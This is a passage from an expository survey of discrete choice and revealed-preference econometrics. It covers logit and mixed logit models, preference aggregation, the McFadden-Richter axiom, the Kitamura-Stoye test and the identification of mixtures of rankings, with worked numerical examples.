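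The level of the reward is arbitrary here, as it was for the sandwiches. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons within prompts can't show whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another. Strictly, only the level is arbitrary, although Raheja and Pochhi call the reward "scale-free". Doubling the two rewards above would change the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83. As in any logit model, the scale is fixed only relative to the noise in people's choices.

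One popular method, direct preference optimization, relies on the arbitrary level to do without a separate reward model. It writes the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

r(x,y) = β·ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·ln Z(x).

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is a fixed earlier version of it, and β sets how strongly training keeps the two close. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody could compute. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the formula compares two responses to the same prompt, and developers can train the language model directly on people's choices.

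If people rank several responses instead of picking one, the Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of logit choices, each from the responses still left. With the lunch-counter numbers, the chance of ranking soup first, pie second and nothing last is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Giving each response a single reward also limits which patterns of choice the model can fit, because the log-odds of picking A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. If people pick response A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time, a model that fits both shares must predict that they will pick A over C about 84% of the time. If they instead pick C over A 70% of the time, and each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. People who each have a consistent ranking but disagree with one another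 can produce a milder cycle of this kind, with all three shares as high as two thirds.

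## Allowing for different tastes

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. The logit model gives the car and the red bus equal utility because they have equal shares, and it gives the blue bus the same utility because only the color differs. It therefore predicts that a third of commuters will choose each, which means a sixth of all commuters would switch from driving to taking a bus. If half the commuters always drive and the other half always take a bus, the blue bus takes riders only from the red one, so the car keeps its 50% share and each bus gets 25%.

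The logit model fails here because it gives everyone the same utilities apart from independent noise. Suppose instead that half the commuters get t more utility from driving than from either bus, the other half get t less, and each half follows its own logit model:

| Difference t | Drive, with one bus | Drive, with two buses | Take each of the two buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
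| 2 | 50% | 42.5% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 50% | 48.7% | 25.7% |

Within each half, the odds of driving rather than taking the red bus are the same with or without the blue one. The odds for the whole town change because the blue bus takes most of its riders from the red one.

Another remedy is to let similar options share part of their noise. Bierlaire, in *Mixture Models*, adds one random term to the utilities of the motorized options (bus, train and car) and another to those of the private options (car, bicycle and walking). Someone with a high value of the first term tends to like all the motorized options, so if the bus stops running, she is more likely to switch to the train or the car than to walk.

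### Latent classes and mixed logit

The table above shows a latent-class model with two classes. The word "latent" means that the analyst doesn't know who belongs to which class. If class c makes up a share s_c of the population, the probability of option i is

P(i) = Σ_c s_c · P_c(i),

where P_c is the logit formula with that class's utilities. To fit the model, a computer starts with a guess at the classes and works out how likely each person is to belong to each one. With t = 2, a commuter who drove once has an 88% chance of belonging to the class that prefers driving, and one who drove twice has a 98% chance. The computer then refits each class's logit model, weighting people by these chances, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

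The results are easy to read, since each class has its own coefficients and size. But the model assumes everyone in a class has the same tastes, and the analyst has to choose the number of classes. Adding a class never worsens the fit to the choices used to estimate the model, so the analyst needs to penalize extra classes or test the model on other choices to decide when to stop.

The mixed logit model lets tastes vary continuously. The coefficients β follow a distribution f across people, often a normal one, and the analyst estimates its parameters θ, such as the mean and standard deviation. As Woerman, in *Week 11*, explains, the choice probability is then a weighted average of logit probabilities:

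P(i) = ∫ Lᵢ(β) · f(β|θ) dβ,

where Lᵢ(β) is the logit probability for someone with coefficients β. This suits tastes that vary by degree, such as how much people mind paying more. The chosen distribution can have odd implications, though. If the price coefficient is normal with mean −0.4 and standard deviation 0.4, the model implies that 16% of people prefer higher prices. A lognormal distribution avoids this by giving everyone's coefficient the same sign, but it may include many people who barely care about price and would pay absurd amounts for small improvements.

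### Simulating the likelihood

The integral has no exact formula, so analysts approximate it with random draws. *Maximum Simulated Likelihood* (Cameron, 2021) describes the method. We can follow it for one commuter, Ana, who drove to work on both recorded days. Driving gives each commuter β more utility than the bus, and β is normally distributed across commuters.

The computer starts from a guess at the distribution, say a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and draws values of β from it. For each draw, it calculates the probability of everything Ana did:

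| Draw of β | Probability of driving once | Probability of driving twice | Share of the column's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.5% |
| −0.6 | 0.354 | 0.126 | 8.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.476 | 33.6% |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 57.1% |
| Average | 0.507 | 0.355 | |

Ana's simulated likelihood is 0.355. As with the ordinary logit model, the computer looks for the parameters that maximize the sum of everyone's log-likelihoods. Here the parameters are the mean and standard deviation, and the computer recalculates every simulated probability each time it adjusts them.

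The computer has to multiply Ana's two probabilities before averaging over the draws, because she has the same tastes on both days. Averaging first would give 0.507² = 0.257 and lose the information in her repeated choice. If every commuter had β = 0, the probability of driving twice would be 0.25, so Ana's record is evidence for a wide spread of tastes. For a commuter who drove on the first day and took the bus on the second, the same four draws give a probability of 0.152, compared with 0.25 if everyone had β = 0, so that record is evidence for a narrow spread.

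Real applications use hundreds or thousands of draws, and the answer is still approximate. Bierlaire fits one model written in four equivalent ways, which should all give the same log-likelihood. With 50,000 draws, the results range from −472.901 to −472.872.

### Hierarchical Bayes

A shop or a survey researcher often wants to know Ana's own tastes as well as the population's. Hierarchical Bayes estimates both. Like the mixed logit, it assumes that each person's tastes come from a population distribution, and it adds a prior distribution for the population's mean and spread. The computer draws plausible tastes for each person, given that person's choices and the current guess at the mean and spread, and then draws a new mean and spread, given everyone's tastes. After many rounds, the variation in the draws shows how uncertain each estimate is.

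The last column of Ana's table shows how this works for one person when the population distribution is known. Since she drove twice, the draws in which she likes driving get more weight. Averaging the probabilities of driving with these weights gives a 78% chance that she'll drive next time. Using only her own record would give 100%, and using only the population average would give 51%. With more days of data, the estimate would depend more on her record and less on everyone else's.

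This is useful when each person has answered perhaps a dozen survey questions, too few to fit a separate model for each person. But with so few choices, the estimates depend heavily on how the analyst assumes tastes are distributed in the population. If commuters fall into two groups with different tastes and the analyst assumes a single bell curve, the estimates for individuals shift towards a middle position that nobody holds.

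### The approximation theorem and its limits

McFadden and Train (2000) proved in *Mixed MNL models for discrete response* that, under mild conditions, mixed logit models can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as the analyst likes. The bus table helps show why. As t grows, the logit noise matters less, and the shares approach the 50%, 25% and 25% of commuters with fixed preferences. A mixture with enough kinds of commuters could approximate a town with any combination of rankings.

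The theorem says that a good approximation exists, but the mixed logit model an analyst actually fits may be far from it. Suppose a café sells coffee in sizes 1, 2 and 3, and the analyst's model has V = β·size, with β varying between customers. Customers with a positive β like the large best and those with a negative β like the small best, so the medium is nobody's favorite. Its logit probability is

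1 / (e^(−β) + 1 + e^β),

which is at most a third for every β, so its average over customers is also at most a third. If 60% of customers buy the medium, no distribution of β can fit. Adding the square of size to the model, or a separate constant for each size, would solve the problem. McFadden and Train also provide a test for whether a mixing distribution is adequate, which works like a test for omitted variables.

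The theorem also covers only random utility models, in which adding an option can never raise another option's share. Real choices can break this rule. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, adapts a well-known example in which nobody orders the frog legs, but seeing them on the menu convinces diners that the chef is good, so more of them order dishes that are hard to cook. No mixed logit with fixed tastes can reproduce this. Even a model that fits every share may have the wrong distribution of tastes, because different distributions can produce the same shares.

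### Separating noise from taste

Suppose each person in a group chooses once between A and B, and half choose A. Everyone may have tossed a coin, or half may always want A and the other half always want B. One choice per person can't distinguish these cases. If everyone chooses twice, 50% repeat their first choice in the coin-toss case and 100% in the fixed-preference case.

The difference matters for predicting what individuals will do. In the first case, an airline that serves each passenger the meal she chose last time will give only half of them what they would have picked this time. In the second case, it will get everyone's meal right.

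The two-bus shares of 50%, 25% and 25% show that people treat the two buses as near-copies, but we still can't tell from them whether the town has committed drivers. The shares would be the same if every commuter were equally likely each morning to prefer driving or taking a bus.

Real groups usually fall between the extremes. Suppose each person picks A with her own fixed probability p, and p averages one half across the group. Then

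share who repeat their choice = 1/2 + 2 × (variance of p).

If 80% of people make the same choice twice, the variance of p is 0.15. But this doesn't determine the distribution of p. Perhaps 60% of people have fixed tastes and the other 40% choose at random, or perhaps everyone has a favorite and picks it 89% of the time. A third choice doesn't help, because in both cases 70% of people would make the same choice all three times. With a fourth choice, 65% would choose the same option every time in the first case and 62% in the second, so telling them apart would take at least four choices per person and a lot of people.

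These calculations also assume that one choice doesn't influence the next. In the Medicare data from the second section, where most people kept their old plan, a model without inattention or switching costs would attribute nearly all of that repetition to stable taste.

### How many preferences are there?

Liang asks how to tell errors from differences in preference when choices come from many choice sets. An analyst who uses the Houtman-Maks index from the third section allows only one preference and treats every choice that doesn't fit it as an error. An analyst can instead look for the smallest number of preferences that explains every choice, which treats no choice as an error. Liang's method assigns one penalty to each preference and another to each unexplained choice, then picks the number of preferences with the lowest total penalty.

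She illustrates it with the frog-legs restaurant, which has ten other main dishes. Diners prefer difficult dishes when frog legs are on the menu and easy ones when they aren't, and they sometimes make mistakes. The best fit for each number of preferences leaves this share of choices unexplained:

| Preferences | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices unexplained | 53.4% | 6.9% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.04% |

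Assuming a single preference makes the diners look irrational, while explaining nearly all their choices requires six. On these figures, Liang's method selects two preferences if each added preference is penalized as much as leaving anywhere from about 3% to 46% of the choices unexplained. She suggests checking for a wide range like this because the right penalty depends on facts the analyst doesn't know, such as how often people make mistakes.

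Liang proves that the method finds the true number of preferences with high probability, given enough observations and a suitable penalty. The preferences must also lead to sufficiently different choices. The errors must be scattered, because if many people made the same mistake, the method could count it as a preference.

Liang also reanalyzes a 2012 study by Crawford and Pendakur of purchases of different kinds of milk. They found that a single utility function could explain at most two thirds of the observations and that fitting all 500 subjects' choices perfectly required five. Liang's method identifies some of the five as noise. But finding the number of preferences doesn't reveal what they are. She shows that most sets of several preferences allow exactly the same choices as some other set, even when nobody makes mistakes.

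### Many products and few choices

An online shop may sell millions of products, but each customer buys only a few, too few to fit a separate model for each customer. Sorting customers into a handful of classes may be too crude. In *Revealed Preference at Scale*, Kallus and Udell (2015) instead assume that a few underlying features explain how tastes vary. *Dynamic Assortment Personalization in High Dimensions*, a 2016 paper on the same kind of model, interprets these features as continuous and as describing the preferences of each type of customer.

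With two features, each customer and each product has two numbers. If Ana's are (2, −1) and a curry's are (1, 1), her utility for the curry is 2×1 − 1×1 = 1. For 1,000 customers and 1,000 products, the model needs 4,000 numbers instead of a million utilities. Ana's choices also help estimate the curry's numbers, which help predict how much other customers will like it.

Kallus and Udell put the utilities in a table with a row for each customer type and a column for each product. They maximize the likelihood minus a penalty, the sum of the table's singular values, which favors tables that a few features can explain. If r features are enough, their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

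√(r · K³ · d · ln d / T),

where T is the number of observed choices, K is the size of the largest choice set and d is the average of the numbers of customer types and products. Halving the bound takes four times as many choices. The constant in front is in the thousands, so the formula is more useful for showing how the error scales than for predicting its size.

They tested the method on simulated choices from random sets of ten products, with between 100 and 4,000 customer types and equally many products. It was more accurate than fitting each type separately, and the separate fits came close only with the fewest types and products, the most features (25) and a million choices. The number of choices per type needed for a given accuracy stayed about the same as the numbers of types and products grew. But the simulated tastes did depend on a few features, the analyst knew each customer's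 type, and the shop offered products at random. Real shops choose which products to show people, often based on their past purchases.

### Neural networks and written reviews

In a neural random utility model, a network calculates V from an option's attributes and often the chooser's characteristics, and the logit formula turns these utilities into probabilities. Suppose the network learns that each extra dollar lowers a sandwich's utility by 0.2 up to a price of $5, and by 0.8 above that. If a hot filling adds 0.4, willingness to pay for it is $2 for a $2 sandwich but only 50 cents for a $6 one. An analyst can still calculate willingness to pay at any point, but has no single price coefficient to report. Where there is little data, the network may also calculate that utility rises with price.

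A neural network doesn't remove the bus problem by itself. If it scores each option separately, it still implies that two people with the same recorded characteristics have the same tastes apart from independent noise. A network that takes the whole choice set as input can avoid this and can even fit the frog-legs example, but it may no longer correspond to any random utility model.

Online platforms have long predicted tastes with collaborative filtering, which learns from the recorded clicks, ratings or purchases of many users. A common version, matrix factorization, gives each user and each item a list of numbers, much as Kallus and Udell do. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compared matrix factorization with a language model, GPT-5, on six large datasets, three from Amazon and three from the book site Goodreads. GPT-5 received item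 descriptions and a user's past reviews and predicted which items the user would choose, without any training on the datasets' interactions. They heavily tuned the matrix factorization model and trained it on increasing numbers of interactions.

Matrix factorization and the language model were both scored by how close to the top of a ten-item list they placed the right items. Matrix factorization needed between 800,000 and 10 million interactions to match the language model on the Amazon datasets, and between 300,000 and 1 million on Goodreads. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

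Cruz and colleagues suggest that a review is so informative because it mentions characteristics that many items share, whereas a click records only one choice. A reader's complaint about slow plots, for example, indicates their taste in thousands of books. People's own words predicted their choices well in these datasets, although Kallus and Udell had dismissed stated preferences as unreliable. However, the million interactions came from many users, and GPT-5 had already learned about books and products from an enormous amount of other text. The comparison also covers only people who write reviews, and they may not be typical.

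Written profiles have done less well when a language model produces them from users' behavior. *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Agah, 2026) reports that numerical profiles predicted better for the roughly four fifths of a streaming platform's users who had habitual tastes. Written profiles were better for users exploring something new, but they also steered recommendations towards popular titles. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) reports that adding written profiles to numerical ones at Spotify raised a measure of how well the system predicted future tracks by 0.6% and a measure for search results by 2.2%. These results are compatible with those of Cruz and colleagues, because a summary of someone's clicks mostly restates the clicks, while a review can give reasons that the clicks don't contain.

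Matrix factorization is hard to interpret because its numbers have no fixed meaning. Doubling every user's first number and halving every item's first number leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so do many ways of mixing the features together. A language model's direct predictions are no easier to interpret, because they come without coefficients showing how much each remark in a review counted.

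Cruz and colleagues recovered much of what was missing by using language models to extract thousands of readable item characteristics from the text, along with each user's stated preferences about them. Predictions from these were as accurate as those from the text itself. An earlier workshop paper, *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026), found that even a compact table of such features kept most of the text's predictive power. An analyst can use these features to see that a reader likes short chapters and dislikes slow plots, but needs choices at different prices to estimate what she would pay to get the first or avoid the second.

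## Testing what group totals say about the people behind them

Ana and Ben, from the first section, each have 10 to spend in each of two weeks. At prices (2,1), Ana buys (3,4) and Ben buys (5,0). At prices (1,2), Ana buys (0,5) and Ben buys (4,3). Each person's choices are consistent, but their average purchases, (4,2) and then (2,4), contradict each other.

This happens because the price change makes Ana worse off, so she buys less bread, and makes Ben better off, so he buys more milk. Together they buy less bread and more milk, even though bread has become cheaper and milk more expensive.

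### When a group behaves like one person

Economists often treat a population as a single "representative consumer" whose purchases match the group's totals. In 1953, the economist W. M. Gorman gave the condition under which this works however income is divided. At prices p, person i with income m must buy

xᵢ(p, m) = aᵢ(p) + b(p)·m.

The term aᵢ can differ between people, but b must be the same for everyone, so at given prices they all spend an extra unit of money in the same way. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) describes this as a requirement that people's income expansion paths, the lines their purchases follow as income rises, be straight and parallel. Total purchases then equal the sum of the aᵢ plus b times total income, so they don't depend on how income is divided among people.

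Suppose bread and milk both cost 1. Cara always buys two pints of milk first, Dan always buys three loaves first, and each then splits the remaining money equally between the two goods. With 10 each, they buy 10.5 loaves and 9.5 pints in total. If Cara gives Dan 2, she buys one fewer loaf and one fewer pint, he buys one more of each, and the totals stay the same. Ana and Ben don't fit this pattern, because Ana buys more bread when she is better off and Ben buys more milk when he is.

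Few real populations would fit it either. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, conclude that Gorman's representative "almost never exists". They study a less demanding case, where the representative's preferences may depend on how income is divided. If incomes are fixed and each person's purchases double when their budget doubles, the totals always match the choices of one consistent consumer. This consumer's preferences can be found from E(p), the least money needed to reach one unit of utility at prices p. The logarithm of the consumer's E(p) is the average of the logarithms of each person's E(p), weighted by their shares of total income.

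For example, suppose Eve always spends 80% of her money on bread and Finn always spends 20%. If each has 10 to spend, together they spend half their income on bread at any prices, as would one person who always spends half her money on bread. If Eve had 15 and Finn had 5, they would spend 65% on bread, so a single person whose spending matched theirs would have different tastes.

Even a representative who fits every total can be a poor guide to welfare. Suppose the price of bread halves. We can measure each person's gain by the extra money that would have been equally good for them at the old prices:

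| Two people with 10 each | One person's gain | The other's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both spend 50% on bread | 4.14 | 4.14 | 8.28 |
| Eve spends 80%, Finn 20% | 7.41 | 1.49 | 8.90 |
| One buys only bread, the other only milk | 10 | 0 | 10 |

All three pairs buy the same totals at every price, so nobody can use sales data to tell them apart. The representative consumer's gain is 8.28, the lowest of the three. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove that, in their setting, the representative consumer's gain is always the lowest one compatible with the totals. They suggest that this may explain why recent studies find such small gains from trade.

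Groups that share income are an exception to this pessimism. Under mild assumptions, a family behaves like one consumer if it divides its money to maximize an agreed measure of its welfare. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) makes a related point about finite records. If the individuals' purchases and the totals are both consistent, an analyst can quite generally construct a representative consumer, as long as she can choose how income is divided at each set of prices.

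### The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem

In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu asked what individuals' consistent choices imply for a market. In their setting, people start with goods instead of money and can sell some to buy others. The group's excess demand for a good is the amount people want minus the amount they have. If everyone has ordinary preferences, excess demand is continuous and depends only on relative prices. Its total value across all goods is then also zero, because people spend exactly what they earn.

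By the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem, these are essentially the only restrictions. When prices are kept away from zero, any function with these properties is the excess demand of some population of consistent people, with at least as many people as goods. A group of consistent people therefore may not behave like one consistent person. Demand for a good can also rise with its price, and a market can have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand.

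The theorem's proof constructs a population to fit the function, with whatever preferences and possessions are needed. Real populations may look nothing like it, so the theorem doesn't imply that every pattern is equally likely in real markets. The theorem also assumes that people earn money by selling goods, so their incomes change with prices. Mantel showed that the result holds even if each person's purchases double when their income doubles, whereas with fixed incomes this assumption guarantees a representative consumer. Fixed incomes alone don't guarantee one, though. In 1999, Pierre-André Chiappori and Ivar Ekeland proved a version of the theorem for market demand with fixed incomes that applies to small ranges of prices.

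Some totals are still informative despite the theorem when the analyst knows people's budgets. Suppose everyone has 10 to spend each week, and the average purchase is (5,0) at prices (2,1) in the first week and (0,5) at prices (1,2) in the second. Nobody can afford more than five loaves in the first week, so the average can be five only if everyone buys five. By the same reasoning, everyone buys five pints in the second week. Each bundle would have cost only 5 in the other week, so everyone's choices are inconsistent.

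Totals are rarely this extreme. An analyst can learn more from the whole distribution of purchases, such as how many shoppers bought mostly bread, even without knowing who bought what in both weeks.

### The axiom of revealed stochastic preference

The weaker question is whether some mix of consistent people could have produced the observed shares. Suppose again that everyone has 10 to spend, first at prices (2,1) and then at (1,2). As in the third section, a shopper contradicts herself if she spends more than two thirds of her money on the more expensive good both times. The bundles that put more than two thirds of the money into that good form the "expensive end" of each budget.

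If 60% of shoppers choose from the dear end in the first week and 50% of the same shoppers do so in the second, the shares add up to 110%, so at least 10% must have chosen from it in both weeks. Choosing from the dear end both times is inconsistent, so no mix of consistent people fits these shares. With Ana and Ben, the share is 50% in each week, which is allowed because the total is exactly 100%.

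Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter turned this reasoning into a general condition, the axiom of revealed stochastic preference. An analyst writes down any list of yes-or-no questions about choices, such as "Does the person choose from the dear end in the first week?", and may repeat a question. The shares of people for whom the answer is yes can't add up to more than the largest number of yeses that one consistent person could give. In symbols, with π(T) for the share who choose from T,

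π(T₁) + π(T₂) + … + π(Tₘ) ≤ the most yeses any consistent person gives to T₁, …, Tₘ.

In the example, a consistent person can give only one yes. The axiom also covers choices without prices. Anyone with a strict ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the shares of people agreeing with each can't add up to more than 2. Disagreement between consistent people can therefore produce a cycle in which each share is two thirds, but not one in which each is 70%.

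The axiom is necessary because the sum for a group is the average of its members' sums, and an average can't exceed the maximum. Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, proves in one paragraph that it is also sufficient. The shares that mixes of consistent people can produce form a solid shape with flat sides. Each corner represents the choices of one consistent type. If the observed shares lie outside this shape, a flat surface separates them from it, and the tilt of that surface gives a list of questions for which the axiom fails.

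### Kitamura and Stoye's test

There are infinitely many possible utility functions, so an analyst can't try every mix of them. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2018) reduces the problem to a finite one and allows for sampling error.

They first cut each budget into patches. All the bundles in a patch lie on the same side of every other budget, so choosing any of them reveals the same preferences. Then they list every way of choosing one patch from each budget that satisfies GARP, the consistency condition from the third section. Each one describes a type of consistent person. Finally, they check whether a mixture of these types, with no negative shares, could produce the observed share of choices in each patch.

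With two budgets, the patches are the dear end and the other end of each. Ignoring the single point where the budgets cross, the list has three types, and we can solve for the shares that would produce 60% and 50%:

| Choice in the first week | Choice in the second week | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dear end | Other end | 0.6 |
| Other end | Dear end | 0.5 |
| Other end | Other end | −0.1 |

The check fails because a share of people cannot be −10%. The closest possible mixture has 55% of people choosing the expensive end only in the first week and 45% choosing it only in the second, which makes all four patch shares wrong by 0.05.

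The test statistic is the sample size times the squared distance between the observed shares and the closest mixture, where the analyst can give some patches more weight. With equal weights and 100 shoppers in each week, it is 200 × 4 × 0.05² = 2. To judge whether chance could produce such a distance, Kitamura and Stoye adjust the data so that a mixture fits, then resample them repeatedly. In this simple case, we can calculate the probability directly. If the true shares added up to 1, samples of 100 shoppers a week would give a sum of 1.1 or more about 9% of the time. With 1,000 shoppers a week, this would almost never happen.

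Comparing budgets two at a time isn't always enough. In the first section, a woman bought A, B and C at prices (2,1,1), (1,2,1) and (1,1,2), and her choices formed a cycle although no two of them conflicted. Each of her three budgets has four patches, which makes 64 possible combinations, of which 25 are consistent. Suppose 70% of shoppers choose from A's patch on the first budget, 70% from B's on the second and 70% from C's on the third, while the rest choose bundles they couldn't afford on either of the other budgets. Every pair of budgets passes. But a consistent person can make at most two of the woman's three choices, so in any mix of the 25 consistent types the three shares add up to at most 200%. Here they add up to 210%, so no mix fits.

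### Household spending in Britain

Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to the UK Family Expenditure Survey from 1975 to 1999, using 26,341 observations of households with a car and at least one child. The survey interviewed different households each year, so the data can't be used to check whether an individual household was consistent over time. Kitamura and Stoye grouped spending into food, other nondurable goods, and services, and in some tests separated clothing and alcoholic drinks. For each year, they estimated how purchases would be distributed if every household had the median budget. They used household income to correct for the possibility that households that spend more also have different tastes.

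Each of the 75 tests covered a block of seven or eight consecutive years. The longest list of household types had 336,467 entries. In 67 of the tests, no mixture of types fitted the estimated shares exactly, but the lowest p-value was 0.13. The estimates therefore usually differed from what a population of households with stable, consistent preferences would produce, but never by more than sampling error could explain.

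Kitamura and Stoye suggest why small violations were so common. When prices change only slightly, the budgets for two years nearly coincide, and people who choose from the left of one will mostly choose from the left of the other. The contradictory segments are the left of one budget and the right of the other, so their true shares add up to just under 1. Because each year's share is estimated separately, the estimated sum can easily exceed 1. In one case from the 1984 to 1991 block, it was 1.006.

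This is only moderate evidence that the households were consistent. Budgets tended to grow over time, and when one budget lies entirely inside another, any choices from the two are compatible. For 1993 to 1999, the three-good test had only nine patches for seven budgets. The test can detect violations when budgets cross often and samples are large. In simulations with three budgets, it rejected three inconsistent populations at least 97% of the time with 1,000 people per budget, but only 20% to 93% of the time with 100. The test also assumes that the mix of tastes stayed the same over each block.

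*It's complicated* (Hubner, 2026) uses the same statistical theory and does find a violation. Researchers often use single people's purchases to work out what each partner in a couple wants, which assumes that living with a partner doesn't change people's preferences. Hubner compares real couples with hypothetical couples made up of single people. If preferences are stable, there must be enough singles of each type to match the partners in the real couples. He rejects stable preferences in Dutch, Russian and Spanish household data, even though the test allows people's tastes to affect their chances of finding a partner.

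### Many populations behind the same shares

When a mixture does fit, it may not be the only one. Here are two populations choosing between an apple, a banana, cherries and a dragonfruit:

| | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| North Town | apple > banana > cherries > dragonfruit | banana > apple > dragonfruit > cherries |
| South Town | apple > banana > dragonfruit > cherries | banana > apple > cherries > dragonfruit |

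In both towns, when the apple and the banana are both available, half the people choose the apple and half the banana. If only one of those two is available, everyone takes it. If neither is, half choose the cherries and half the dragonfruit. The shares are the same in both towns for every possible set of options, yet no ranking occurs in both. The economist Peter Fishburn published this example in 1998, and *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024) presents it with fruit as the options.

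The towns differ in which tastes go together. In North Town, everyone who prefers the apple to the banana also prefers cherries to dragonfruit, while in South Town everyone who prefers the apple prefers dragonfruit to cherries. A shop that wants to send apple buyers a voucher for whichever of cherries or dragonfruit they like more needs to know which town it is in. It can't learn this from any amount of data on shares, but it can by following individuals. If people choose once between the apple and the banana and once between the cherries and the dragonfruit, the apple buyers will take cherries in North Town and dragonfruit in South Town, provided their tastes stay the same. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) makes the general point that data on the same people's choices from several sets can help identify the mix.

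Counting shows why the problem starts with four options. If an analyst knows the shares for every choice set, the number of independent shares for n options is n·2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2ⁿ + 1. The number of unknowns is the number of rankings minus one, since their shares must add up to 1:

| Options | Independent shares in the data | Unknown shares of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 17 | 23 |
| 5 | 49 | 119 |
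| 10 | 4,097 | 3,628,799 |

With three options, the data always determine the mix of rankings. With more, they sometimes still do, because the share of people with a given ranking can't be negative. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, explains exactly when by treating each ranking as a route. A person starts with all the options and removes her favorite, then her next favorite, and so on until none are left. Both rankings in North Town pass through the set of cherries and dragonfruit. Half the people reach that set after removing the banana last, and half after removing the apple last. Half then remove the cherries, and half the dragonfruit.

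The choice shares reveal how many people rank a given group of options at the top and a given option next, but not which orderings of the top group go with which orderings of the rest. Turansick proves that the mix of rankings is unique unless two types agree on which options make up the top group but order both that group and the remaining options differently. Caradonna and Turansick show that any mix behind a given set of shares can be turned into any other by a series of swaps, in which two such types exchange the lower parts of their rankings.

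### Assumptions that single out one mix

An analyst can restore uniqueness by restricting the rankings people may have. One common assumption is that the options have a fixed order and people lie along a single scale, where moving along the scale only shifts preferences towards options earlier in the order. With the order apple, banana, cherries, dragonfruit, North Town satisfies this assumption and South Town doesn't. If we swap the cherries and the dragonfruit in the order, only South Town satisfies it. The assumption therefore identifies a single mix, but which one depends on the order the analyst chooses.

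Group totals can reveal more when people choose between lotteries. Suppose the prizes are 0, 50 and 100, and everyone maximizes expected utility, the average utility of the prizes weighted by their probabilities. We can set the utility of 0 to 0 and of 100 to 1, so people differ only in u, their utility for 50. Someone prefers 50 for certain to a chance t of winning 100 if u is greater than t. If 75% take the certain 50 over a 50% chance, and 30% take it over an 80% chance, then 45% of people have a u between 0.5 and 0.8. Varying t gives the whole distribution of u. With more prizes, comparisons between suitable lotteries also reveal how people's utilities for different prizes are related.

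But many people don't maximize expected utility. Lin (2026) finds in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* that the mix remains unique if people also differ in how much they dislike disappointing outcomes, which adds one number per person. Under another modest extension, in which people weight prizes differently, the mix is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. An analyst therefore can't assume that the mix is unique just because a model is close to expected utility.

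Chambers and Turansick show in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that, as the number of options grows, the fraction of rankings a model can allow while keeping the mix unique falls rapidly towards zero. With ten options, the counts above imply that a fixed list of types can include at most 4,098 of the 3,628,800 rankings, about 0.1%, if the shares must always determine the mix.

### Faster tests

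The number of rankings also makes testing hard. Twenty-five options can be ranked in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways, far too many to list. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, instead work with the steps in Turansick's routes. For n options there are n·2ⁿ⁻¹ steps, or about 419 million for 25 options.

If the data cover every choice set, the number of people taking each step follows directly from the shares. For example, the share who rank A first and B second out of A, B and C is

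P(B from {B, C}) − P(B from {A, B, C}).

This is negative if adding A makes more people choose B, as adding frog legs to the menu did for other dishes in the last section. The shares fit some mix of rankings if and only if no step has a negative number of people. When the data don't include some choice sets, Chang and colleagues treat the missing shares as additional unknowns.

One of their algorithms starts with a few rankings and finds the mixture closest to the data. It then looks for the ranking that would improve the fit most, adds it and repeats. Finding that ranking used to be the slow part, but on the network of steps it becomes a search for the shortest route, which a graphics processor can do quickly. Testing all 25 years of the UK data together took 9.6 hours with an earlier method and 49 seconds with theirs.

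A team studying choice overload, the idea that long lists of options put people off choosing, collected pilot data with 25 options but published results from a smaller dataset, largely because the tests were too slow. One test of the pilot data now takes 25 minutes instead of 57 hours. Chang and colleagues found stronger evidence against a mix of stable rankings when they used all 25 options than when they used most smaller subsets. They also tested choices by two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Neither model's choices fitted any mix of rankings, and GPT-6 Luna's were further from fitting.

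The algorithms gain this speed by using more memory, since they must store a number for every step. On a desktop computer with 32 GB of graphics memory, they can handle at most 24 to 35 options, depending on the algorithm.

### Different tastes or difficult comparisons?

In an experiment with snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. If everyone had the same utilities and the same noise, a logit model fitted to the first two shares would predict 88% for the third. Other standard models of a single random chooser would imply at least 84%. A researcher might conclude that people choose more randomly between a chocolate bar and a fruit snack because they find the two hard to compare.

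Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows that different tastes can explain the same numbers:

| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat > M&M's > Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks > KitKat > M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks > M&M's > KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat > Fruit Snacks > M&M's | 3% |

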